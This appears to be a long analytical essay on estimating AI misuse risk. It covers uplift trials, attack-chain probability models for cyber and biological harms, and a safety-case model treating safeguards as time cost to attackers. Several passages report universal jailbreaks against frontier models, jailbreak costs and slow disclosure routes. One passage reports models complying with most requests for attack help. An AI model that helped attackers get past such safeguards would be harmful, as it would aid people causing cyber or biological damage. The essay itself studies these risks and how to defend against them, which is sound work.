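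But small trials don't always show progress between models. In Anthropic's protocol trials, biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The small sample or the extra day might explain the apparent decline.

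Later tests suggest that models help more, but they measure uplift less directly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave PhD chemists significant uplift over an internet-only group, though the test compared seven people with the model to three without. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from disease, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. Markers estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams did it in 16 hours, which is about 36 times faster if the estimate is right, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure the speedup directly.

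In September, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although markers couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. In the other human-run tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card, experts and scientifically trained staff probed the model, again with no internet-only group. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that Anthropic relies mainly on such probing by people to judge that Mythos 5.1 stays below its higher biological and chemical risk threshold.

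Peppin and colleagues described the evidence as thin, and that is still partly true. Hong's trial used random assignment, blinded marking and real laboratory work, which addressed many of the objections to earlier methods. The computer-based results also make it hard to argue that models add little to what a novice can find online. But the best-controlled evidence is about the oldest of these models, and studies of the newest ones have tiny comparison groups or none.

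METR's post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though the next should be quicker to set up. Even with two trials a year, decisions about some models would have to rely on results from their predecessors. According to the post, this reliance is tolerable only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten safeguards after release. Developers can't tighten safeguards on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

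### Where uplift enters a risk estimate

A model can raise the number of people capable of an attack, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage from each success. Suppose 200 people a year attempt a certain fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly loss is $2 million. If a model doubles the chance of success, the loss rises to $4 million. If the better odds also attract another 100 people who are just as able, the loss rises to $6 million. If the model also makes each successful fraud 20% more costly, the loss reaches $7.2 million. A trial of the fraud might correctly find that the model doubles the chance of success, a relative uplift of 2, even though the yearly loss would be 3.6 times as high.

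Trials mostly measure the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds after deciding to try. They can't show how many more people would decide to try, because researchers recruit and pay the participants. Payment can also keep participants from giving up, which hides any benefit a model has in helping people succeed before they quit. In Hong's trial, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks, whereas by Righetti's figures on persistence, about half of the real attackers who lasted one month would have given up by the end of the second. Participants with the models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, which could matter more outside a trial, where people are more likely to quit.

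An analyst also has to avoid counting the same help twice. If the estimate includes only attempts by capable people, as Righetti's does, better laboratory performance should be counted as an increase in the share of people who are capable. Using it again to raise their chance of success would square the effect. For the share of capable people, absolute uplift is usually more convenient than relative uplift, because in a population of 20 million a gain of one percentage point adds 200,000 capable people, whatever the relative uplift.

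Relative uplift for one group doesn't multiply the total risk by the same amount. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists, who associated a future fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. These estimates can be consistent. If novices accounted for a quarter of the baseline risk and a model made them five times as likely to succeed, their contribution would grow from 0.25 to 1.25. The remaining 0.75, from experts and accidents, would stay the same, so the total would double.

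## Multiplying through the steps of an attack and finding the bottleneck

An uplift trial covers one task or a few, but an attack is a series of tasks. A scammer has to find a victim, win the victim's trust, get the money and keep it. Help with one task raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds by an amount that depends on how hard the other tasks are.

### A chain of steps

If every step must succeed, the chance that the attack succeeds is

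P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of passing the first step, and each later p is the chance of passing that step for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has four steps with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. The product is 0.018, so about one attempt in 56 succeeds. The fourth step is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success.

An AI model that made the second step certain would raise that step's probability by 20 percentage points, but it would raise the total by only 25%, from 0.018 to 0.0225. A model that added ten percentage points to the fourth step would triple the total to 0.054. Help with a single step can multiply the total by at most 1/p, where p is that step's probability without the model. This limit is 1.1 for the first step and 20 for the fourth.

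Doubling an attacker's chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance, but this is possible only at steps where the chance is 50% or less to begin with. Defenders don't face this limit, because halving the chance at any step, easy or hard, halves the overall chance. Small improvements across many steps also compound. If a model raises the chance of success at each of eight steps from 0.7 to 0.8, the overall chance rises from 5.8% to 16.8%, almost a threefold increase.

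### Shared skill and repeated tries

The formula is exact if each step's probability is conditional on success at all earlier steps. In practice, people often estimate each step for a typical attacker, which can produce a large error when one cause affects several steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance of passing each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of success. But the skilled half succeed 66% of the time and the others almost never, so the true figure is 33%. Nearly everyone who reaches the later steps is skilled, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% at the first step to 82%, 89% and 90% at the next three.

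A Bayesian network handles this by including the shared cause as a variable. The network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with a probability for each combination of their values. Here, skill would have an arrow to every step, and we would multiply the steps' probabilities separately for each skill level, then average the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches such a network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. In this example, the growth in attacks depends on factors such as which AI tools are available and how well existing filters work.

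Making each step's probability depend on several conditions requires more estimates. Ten steps that each depend on three yes-or-no conditions need 80 probabilities instead of ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this growth among the method's main limits, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists.

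The simple chain also assumes one try at each step. If the attacker in the first example can repeat the fourth step, and each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty tries works is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The chance of the whole attack succeeding rises from 1.8% to 23%. A model that makes it easier to try repeatedly can therefore remove a bottleneck without making any single try more likely to work.

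However, the same 5% might mean that one attacker in twenty has the necessary skill and the others never will, in which case twenty tries are no better than one. Failed tries can also get an attacker caught. If each try has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a one in five chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of ever passing the step is 21%, even with no limit on the number of tries.

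### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built the most detailed method of this kind for AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages.

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep only those that are plausible, have happened often and seem likely to change with AI.

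They then describe each scenario with four factors:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics. Where a step has alternative routes and the attacker can try them all, the chance of passing is one minus the chance that every route fails. Two independent routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If trying one route rules out the other, the attacker's best chance is 0.3.

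The third stage is to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident reports, historical rates and a specialist's review. To see whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one of them twelve probabilities, after falsifying three and the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but only one reviewer was tested.

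Next, the analysts pick indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A benchmark is useful only while the best models still fail a good part of it. The fifth stage links the benchmark to the risk. Experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate the chance that attackers with that model would pass a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers, and revise them. To save time, they skip steps that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time, because even perfect help there would raise the total by less than 18%.

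The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws all its values from a single expert's ranges, so that the expert's optimism or pessimism affects every step instead of averaging out across them. The simulation produces a range for expected yearly damage with AI and another without it.

### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Its two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

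A panel of nine human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and a reason. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

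The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, which allows a comparison with the human panel. The two panels' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, because if three quantities are each half as large, their product is one eighth as large. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

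In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage. Amateur invoice fraud had the largest relative increase, but AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and attempts per actor never contributed most. The estimated risk was much higher still when attackers were assumed to have a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

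The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are hard to trust. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down capable attackers, but they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess goes up. Suppose the most likely baseline damage is $1 million, but a small chance of very large losses brings the average to $3 million. An expert who thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, and gives a narrow, symmetrical range around it, accidentally cuts the average by more than half. The same habit may have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios.

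Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to make comparisons and set priorities. Even comparisons need care, because a quirk in how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty may have been enough to turn an increase into a decrease.

Converting benchmark results into risk estimates adds further distortions. The question put to the experts relies on the assumption that a model which solves one task can solve all the easier ones, but real models don't solve tasks in a fixed order. The best BountyBench result available to the team was for a model that had solved five of 47 tasks. The team ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved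 only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score on Cybench at about 93% in July 2026, compared with 55% for the model used as the state of the art in the nine scenarios. A newer model can now be much more dangerous than its predecessor and score almost the same, so experts would have to repeat their estimates with a harder test.

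### Counting costs instead of chances

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and examines how much AI could reduce the resources that phase needs. The team chose seven typical kinds of attack after studying more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks.

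Ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated how many days of work and how much money a colleague of average skill would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks since 2010. The estimates were meant to show which phases take the most effort.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
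| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivering them | 4 | 8% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Installing software | 2 | 3% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% |

An attack's total cost is the sum of its steps' costs, but its chance of success is the product of their chances, so easing a bottleneck affects the two differently. If AI made preparing the tools ten times cheaper, the average attack would still cost 68% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.5 times as many attacks. Even if that phase were free, the cost would fall by only 36%. In the chain of probabilities, removing the hardest step raised the chance of success twentyfold. A step can also be a bottleneck for cost or for probability without being one for both. For example, guessing a password may cost nothing but nearly always fail, while writing a large program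 may take months but nearly always work.

Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they have a clear definition and can be combined, whereas measuring cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They consider the two approaches complementary, and account for costs through the number of attempts. An advantage of costs is that specialists can estimate them from their own work. The figures are still rough, since only one or two people made the initial estimates for each attack. Dollar averages are especially sensitive to outliers. The mean cost of the final phase was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

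Neither a cheaper step nor an easier one leads directly to more attacks, because attackers first have to change what they do.

### Whether attackers use what a model can do

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a benchmark score covers only part of one component of risk. How often attackers use a capability also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts the capability and whether it makes anything new possible.

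Their main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent, persuasive messages and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. Another monitoring group saw a steady increase until March 2023 and then a sharp drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses mattered that much, writing the messages was probably not the bottleneck. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to measure, since some swindlers are thought to write clumsy messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

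Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 realistic requests for technical help with parts of an attack. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, and between a third and just over half of their answers were correct. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up familiar methods for people who already had some skill but did little for complete beginners.

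The phishing figures end in 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools. They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will use, so broad testing is worthwhile as an early warning. That is a good reason to run the tests, but the scores still can't be read as probabilities of harm.

SaferAI's nine scenarios account for adoption only in part. The experts estimate how many more attackers AI would attract, but the models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and makes full use of it. If full use tripled the damage but only a tenth of attackers had adopted it, total damage would rise by 20%, not 200%. The simulated experts expected a large increase in amateur invoice fraud partly because AI can write personalised messages, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that writing these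 messages was ever what held criminals back. The experts also mentioned researching victims, so the increase could still be real.

### How finely to divide an attack

Splitting an attack into steps can make estimation easier, because a specialist may have a good sense of one step but no idea how likely the whole attack is to succeed, and because a narrow step is easier to match to a benchmark. Murray and colleagues point out that detail can also make the result worse. Someone who estimates whether a state could break into a network draws on how often states have done so by any route, while an analyst who lists the routes will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack when they estimate its steps, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any possible attack.

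The error in the product grows with the number of steps. If each of ten estimates is 10% too high, the product is 2.6 times too high. If each estimate could independently be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.6. If the same misjudgement shifts all ten estimates by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 58.

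Several common mistakes make success look too unlikely: leaving out a route, treating a helpful step as essential, ignoring retries, and multiplying the typical chances of passing each step when skill affects all of them. SaferAI's team tried to avoid unnecessary steps, and asked experts to estimate each step assuming that the attacker had passed the previous one. But their models don't allow for routes nobody listed. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work.

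### Checking the product

One way to check a chain is to test the whole sequence at once. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated company network that an AI agent can take over only by completing 32 steps. No model released before 2026 finished. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten and later six of ten. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, a small improvement in the success rate per step, from 95.1% to 98.4%, would raise the chance of finishing from 20% to 60%.

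Anterola and colleagues multiplied stage-by-stage estimates from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and got 0.084, a seventh of the 0.60 success rate that Mythos Preview achieved in the simulation. That rate comes from only ten runs, but the 95% interval for six successes is 26% to 88%, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The scenario involves criminals extorting a small company, while the simulation involves taking over a network from a fixed starting point, and success there doesn't show that an attack on a real company would work. Anterola and colleagues don't explain the gap, which could come from these differences, from the estimates, or from the mistakes that make a product too low.

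The simulation also shows why a step has no single probability of success. Models performed up to 59% better when they could use ten times as much computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An estimate therefore has to state how much computing power an attacker can use, just as the probability for a chain with retries depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

Real losses would be a better check. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, analysts should review the model. But current losses are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion in 2024. Reported losses are better for tracking yearly changes, provided that victims keep reporting the same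 share. A tenfold rise would probably stand out, but a rise of 20%, as in the example where a tenth of attackers adopt AI, could easily be hidden by changes in reporting, defences and the number of criminals.

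## How safeguards lower risk by raising the attacker's costs

SaferAI's scenarios assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. Developers who run their models only on their own servers try to prevent this with safeguards, but these slow people down more often than they stop them. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested.

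*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they take up. An attacker will spend only so many weeks or months on an attack, so time spent trying to get past safeguards leaves less for the attack itself. The paper's "uplift model" estimates how much that lost time changes the risk. The uplift model is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the purpose as connecting tests of safeguards to decisions about releasing a model.

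The model covers only novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

### Three curves and four equations

The calculation needs three curves:

- The time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends a certain time on it. It rises faster with an AI assistant than without one.
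- The willingness-to-pay distribution shows how long different people would keep trying. (The payment is in time, not money.)
- The evasion cost curve shows how much time an attacker loses to safeguards before getting a given number of requests answered.

Experts estimate the first two, partly from tests of what the model can do, and the third comes from tests of the safeguards. The risk in each situation is then

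R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_pre = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where "none" means that the developer has not released the assistant, "pre" that it is available without safeguards, and "post" that it is available with them. The number of attempts per year is a, and D is the expected damage from each success. The chance of success after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how common it is for people to spend that long. The integral multiplies the two for every length of time and adds up the results, which gives the average chance of success. The assistant's uplift is R_post − R_none, the marginal risk.

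The paper's equation for R_none mistakenly uses p_pre, which the paper defines for attackers who have the unprotected assistant, instead of p_none. Safeguards only slow attackers down, so R_post can't exceed the risk from the unprotected assistant. Anyone who copied the equation would therefore never find an uplift above zero, and every model would pass.

One more equation connects the safeguards to the chance of success:

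p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number an attacker would make per month with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time safeguards add to getting r answers. Suppose 20 requests support a month's work and the safeguards add another month. After two months, the attacker has the same chance of success as after one month without safeguards.

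### A toy example

Every number in this example is invented. There are 100 attempts a year. In 80 of them the attacker gives up after one month, in 15 after three months, and in 5 after a year. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant, and 1 percentage point with an unprotected assistant. If the assistant has safeguards, the attacker must first spend a fixed amount of time getting past them, after which it answers everything. Attackers who would have a better chance of success without the assistant don't use it.

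| Time lost to safeguards | Successes a year, one-month attackers | Three-month attackers | One-year attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unprotected) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| Two weeks | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| One month | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Three months | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Six months | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| One year | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
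| Assistant not released | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The first month of delay halves the total number of successes, because most attackers had only a month to spend on an attack. The next two months remove much less. By the third month, the attackers with a year to spend make 5% of the attempts but account for 78% of the successes. After about eleven months, nobody gains anything from the assistant, so further delay makes no difference.

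A developer can also run the calculation backwards. If it will accept at most 0.5 extra successes a year, the safeguards have to take up a little over two months of an attacker's time.

p_post levels off only if attackers can abandon the assistant, an option the published equations leave out. In those equations, p_post keeps falling towards zero as the delay grows, even below p_none. Strong enough safeguards would then make the assistant appear to prevent attacks that would have happened without it. It might really do so if people waste months on it before giving up, but a developer shouldn't take credit for that without evidence.

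It also matters whether the delay happens once or recurs. Suppose each of the 20 requests in a month's work takes an extra day and a half. Everyone then spends half their time getting past the safeguards, and the total is again about 0.93. But the one-year attackers' chance of success falls from 12% to 6%, whereas a single month's delay at the start cuts it only to 11%. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer bans accounts and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Measures like these can turn a one-off delay into a recurring one, so they should matter most against the most persistent attackers.

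### Measuring the delay

To find E(r), the developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and gives it a set of harmful requests that represents the attack. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate team measures. Clymer and colleagues want a cautious estimate, so the testers are better at this than most novices, can start with the easiest requests, earn more if they succeed, and own no shares in the company.

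Each tester produces a separate curve, and reducing these curves to an average delay can understate the risk. Suppose half of the toy example's one-month attackers lose no time and half lose two months. The average delay is one month, but the group succeeds 0.44 times a year, more than five times as often as it would if every attacker lost exactly one month.

Published jailbreak times are much shorter than the delays in the table. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological requests took its experts 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. That is roughly forty times as long, but losing one working day would lower the toy example's 1.85 successes by less than 2%. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and bans and patches would add to the delay, but a safety case would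 have to show that these effects extend it from hours to weeks.

Other testers measure the cost in money. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That is about half of what Clymer and colleagues' richest novice could spend, so it might deter many novices. But the estimate covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

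### Which way the assumptions push the answer

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | The assistant makes a faster attack possible | Too low |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are evenly spread over time | The assistant attracts more people | Too low |
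| | Safeguards discourage people from starting | Too high |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share what they learn | Too low |
| | One attack puts the police on alert | Too high |
| The assistant affects risk only through time | It also makes attacks more damaging | Too low |
| | Fear of being reported stops some attackers | Too high |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They look elsewhere for the answers that are hardest to get | Too low |
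| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | More answers would speed them up | Too low |

Assuming a fixed number of attempts may be the most serious problem. In Righetti's estimates, intent doubled when AI made success more likely. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts in the toy example, a one-month delay would leave 1.86 successes a year instead of 0.93. The risk without the assistant would still be 0.19, so the uplift would more than double, from 0.75 to 1.68. Assuming that attempts are independent matters less for an expected total. If attempts only tend to succeed or fail together, the average stays the same, but several successes in one year become more likely.

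Setting the last assumption, the number of requests (Q), too high makes the estimated risk too low. In the equation from Clymer and colleagues, a higher Q means that each month of useful work takes more requests, so attackers lose more time to safeguards. If a month of useful work took 40 requests in the toy example instead of 20, each still taking a day and a half, attackers would have a third of their time for useful work instead of half. Clymer and colleagues advise setting Q at an upper bound to be conservative, but a high figure is conservative only in the test of patching, where it lets testers use a new jailbreak more often before the developer fixes it.

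### When safeguards suddenly fail

A delay measured before release can disappear suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by having novices start attempts at random times and making the protected assistant behave like the unprotected one from a chosen moment. Novices already mid-attempt keep the chance of success they have built up and continue at the faster rate. Clymer and colleagues run the simulation many times to estimate how expected damage per year changes.

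In the example, risk stays level until the safeguards fail, then starts climbing to a new plateau and would cross the developer's threshold about three months later. The rise is slow because most attackers still have a lot of work to do when the safeguards fail. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that risk is heading for the threshold, so it acts in time.

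This makes response time a safety quantity, like the test interval of a valve. How short it has to be depends on how long attacks take. In the toy example, suppose the safeguards cost three months and the developer's limit is 0.5 extra successes a year. If the safeguards fail completely and we count each success when the attempt ends, risk crosses the limit in about a week, because so many attackers need only a month. A one-month response would be too slow. The three months in the published example come from its chosen settings and shouldn't be used as a general figure. (The printed pseudo-code also counts progress made before the failure twice, which would make the later risk too high if the actual simulation does the same.)

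The simulation assumes that the failure doesn't attract new attackers. A well-known jailbreak probably would attract some, including people who had given up earlier, and that would shorten the time available.

Attackers may also know about a jailbreak long before the developer does. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier to detect and patch, so an attacker may save it for a more capable model. Several attackers could then strike soon after that model's release, with little warning. Even a reported jailbreak may not reach anyone who can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting one. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, xAI sent only an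 automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Without those figures, outsiders have little reason to believe a developer's promise to fix them within a month.

There is at least one public example of a fast response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, because it had learned of a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. Because export controls prompted the suspension, the episode is weak evidence of how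 quickly a developer would withdraw a profitable model on its own initiative, but it suggests that a repair can take under three weeks.

### Where delay offers little protection

For some harms, an attacker needs only a few answers from the model. If one afternoon's conversation is enough, safeguards have few chances to slow the attacker down, and the developer has no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. They also expect difficulty when many routes lead to harm, because no set of test requests can represent them all.

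AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals from open models, so attackers lose almost no time. The response time is also unlimited, because developers can't patch or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can delay an attacker. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Someone prepared to spend a year on an attack could wait for an open model to catch up, so making safeguards take longer to defeat than the remaining wait adds little delay. That wait can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare for the new capability.

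A less protected closed model has the same effect. This is a problem for the baseline, because R_none is the risk when one particular assistant is unavailable, and attackers might still have others. Suppose two developers sell equally capable assistants with no safeguards. Withdrawing either one alone would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. Both would therefore have an uplift of zero, even though the toy example's attackers would succeed 1.85 times a year instead of 0.19. Every model on the market can thus pass a limit on marginal risk that is applied to one model at a time, while the total risk remains too high.

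The model excludes states and organised groups by definition. They can spend more than $30,000, employ specialists and work for years, so the one-year attackers in the toy example are a better guide to them than the other attackers in it. The safety case has to establish separately that the assistant creates no serious risk except by helping novices along the chosen route. If that claim is wrong, a low estimate of the risk from novices is little evidence that the total risk is low.

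### Little use so far

No developer appears to have published a safety case built on these curves, and Clymer and colleagues do not appear to have revised the model in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety cases for frontier AI as being at an early stage and finds little guidance on how to use risk analysis in them. Anterola and colleagues based the misuse thresholds they proposed in July 2026 on SaferAI's method instead.

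Developers mostly report other measures of safeguards, such as refusal rates. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to get an answer from Astra, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tries could take minutes or weeks, depending on how long each one takes and whether the developer bans the account first, and a refusal rate measures neither. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) compares how often different controls intervene in legitimate and risky biology requests, but it explicitly does not treat its results as evidence of the probability of misuse.

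Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that comes closer to measuring an attacker's costs. It adds up scores for how much capability the jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Like attack potential, the total ranks problems without giving a probability or a number of days. A developer could use the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but would still need to know how long attacks take before setting a deadline for the repair.

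## Whether a probability of deliberate misuse means anything

An analyst who combines estimates of attempts, uplift, attack steps and safeguards gets a figure such as a 1% chance of a deliberate epidemic each year. Some critics call such figures meaningless. They may mean that the figure refers to nothing in the world, that nobody can estimate it accurately, or that it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Each of these objections can be true without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, a badly inaccurate forecast can still refer to something definite, and a very rough one can be enough to settle a decision.

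### What the number could refer to

A probability can be a long-run frequency. If a type of valve fails to open on one demand in a hundred, testing enough valves will show it. Some kinds of misuse can be measured in the same way. A bank that sees thousands of attempted frauds a month can report what share of them succeed. But the probability of an epidemic caused by misuse in 2028 can't be measured this way, because the year happens only once and past years are poor substitutes, since models, safeguards and attackers have changed. The analyst has to choose a reference class, and the estimate depends on that choice. Two of the classes that Righetti used gave rates of attempts that differed by a factor of twenty.

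A probability can also be a degree of belief. Someone who gives an attack next year a probability of 0.3% thinks it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls among 1,000, and would consider $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the attack happens. A degree of belief makes sense even for an event that can happen only once. It describes a person's state of knowledge, so two people can hold different probabilities without either being illogical.

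Some combinations of probability estimates are still logically inconsistent. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, reports the answers of 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Their final forecasts were 0.8% for a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 and 1% for human extinction from an engineered pathogen. Extinction would also be a catastrophe, so if the same students answered both questions, at least some of them gave inconsistent estimates.

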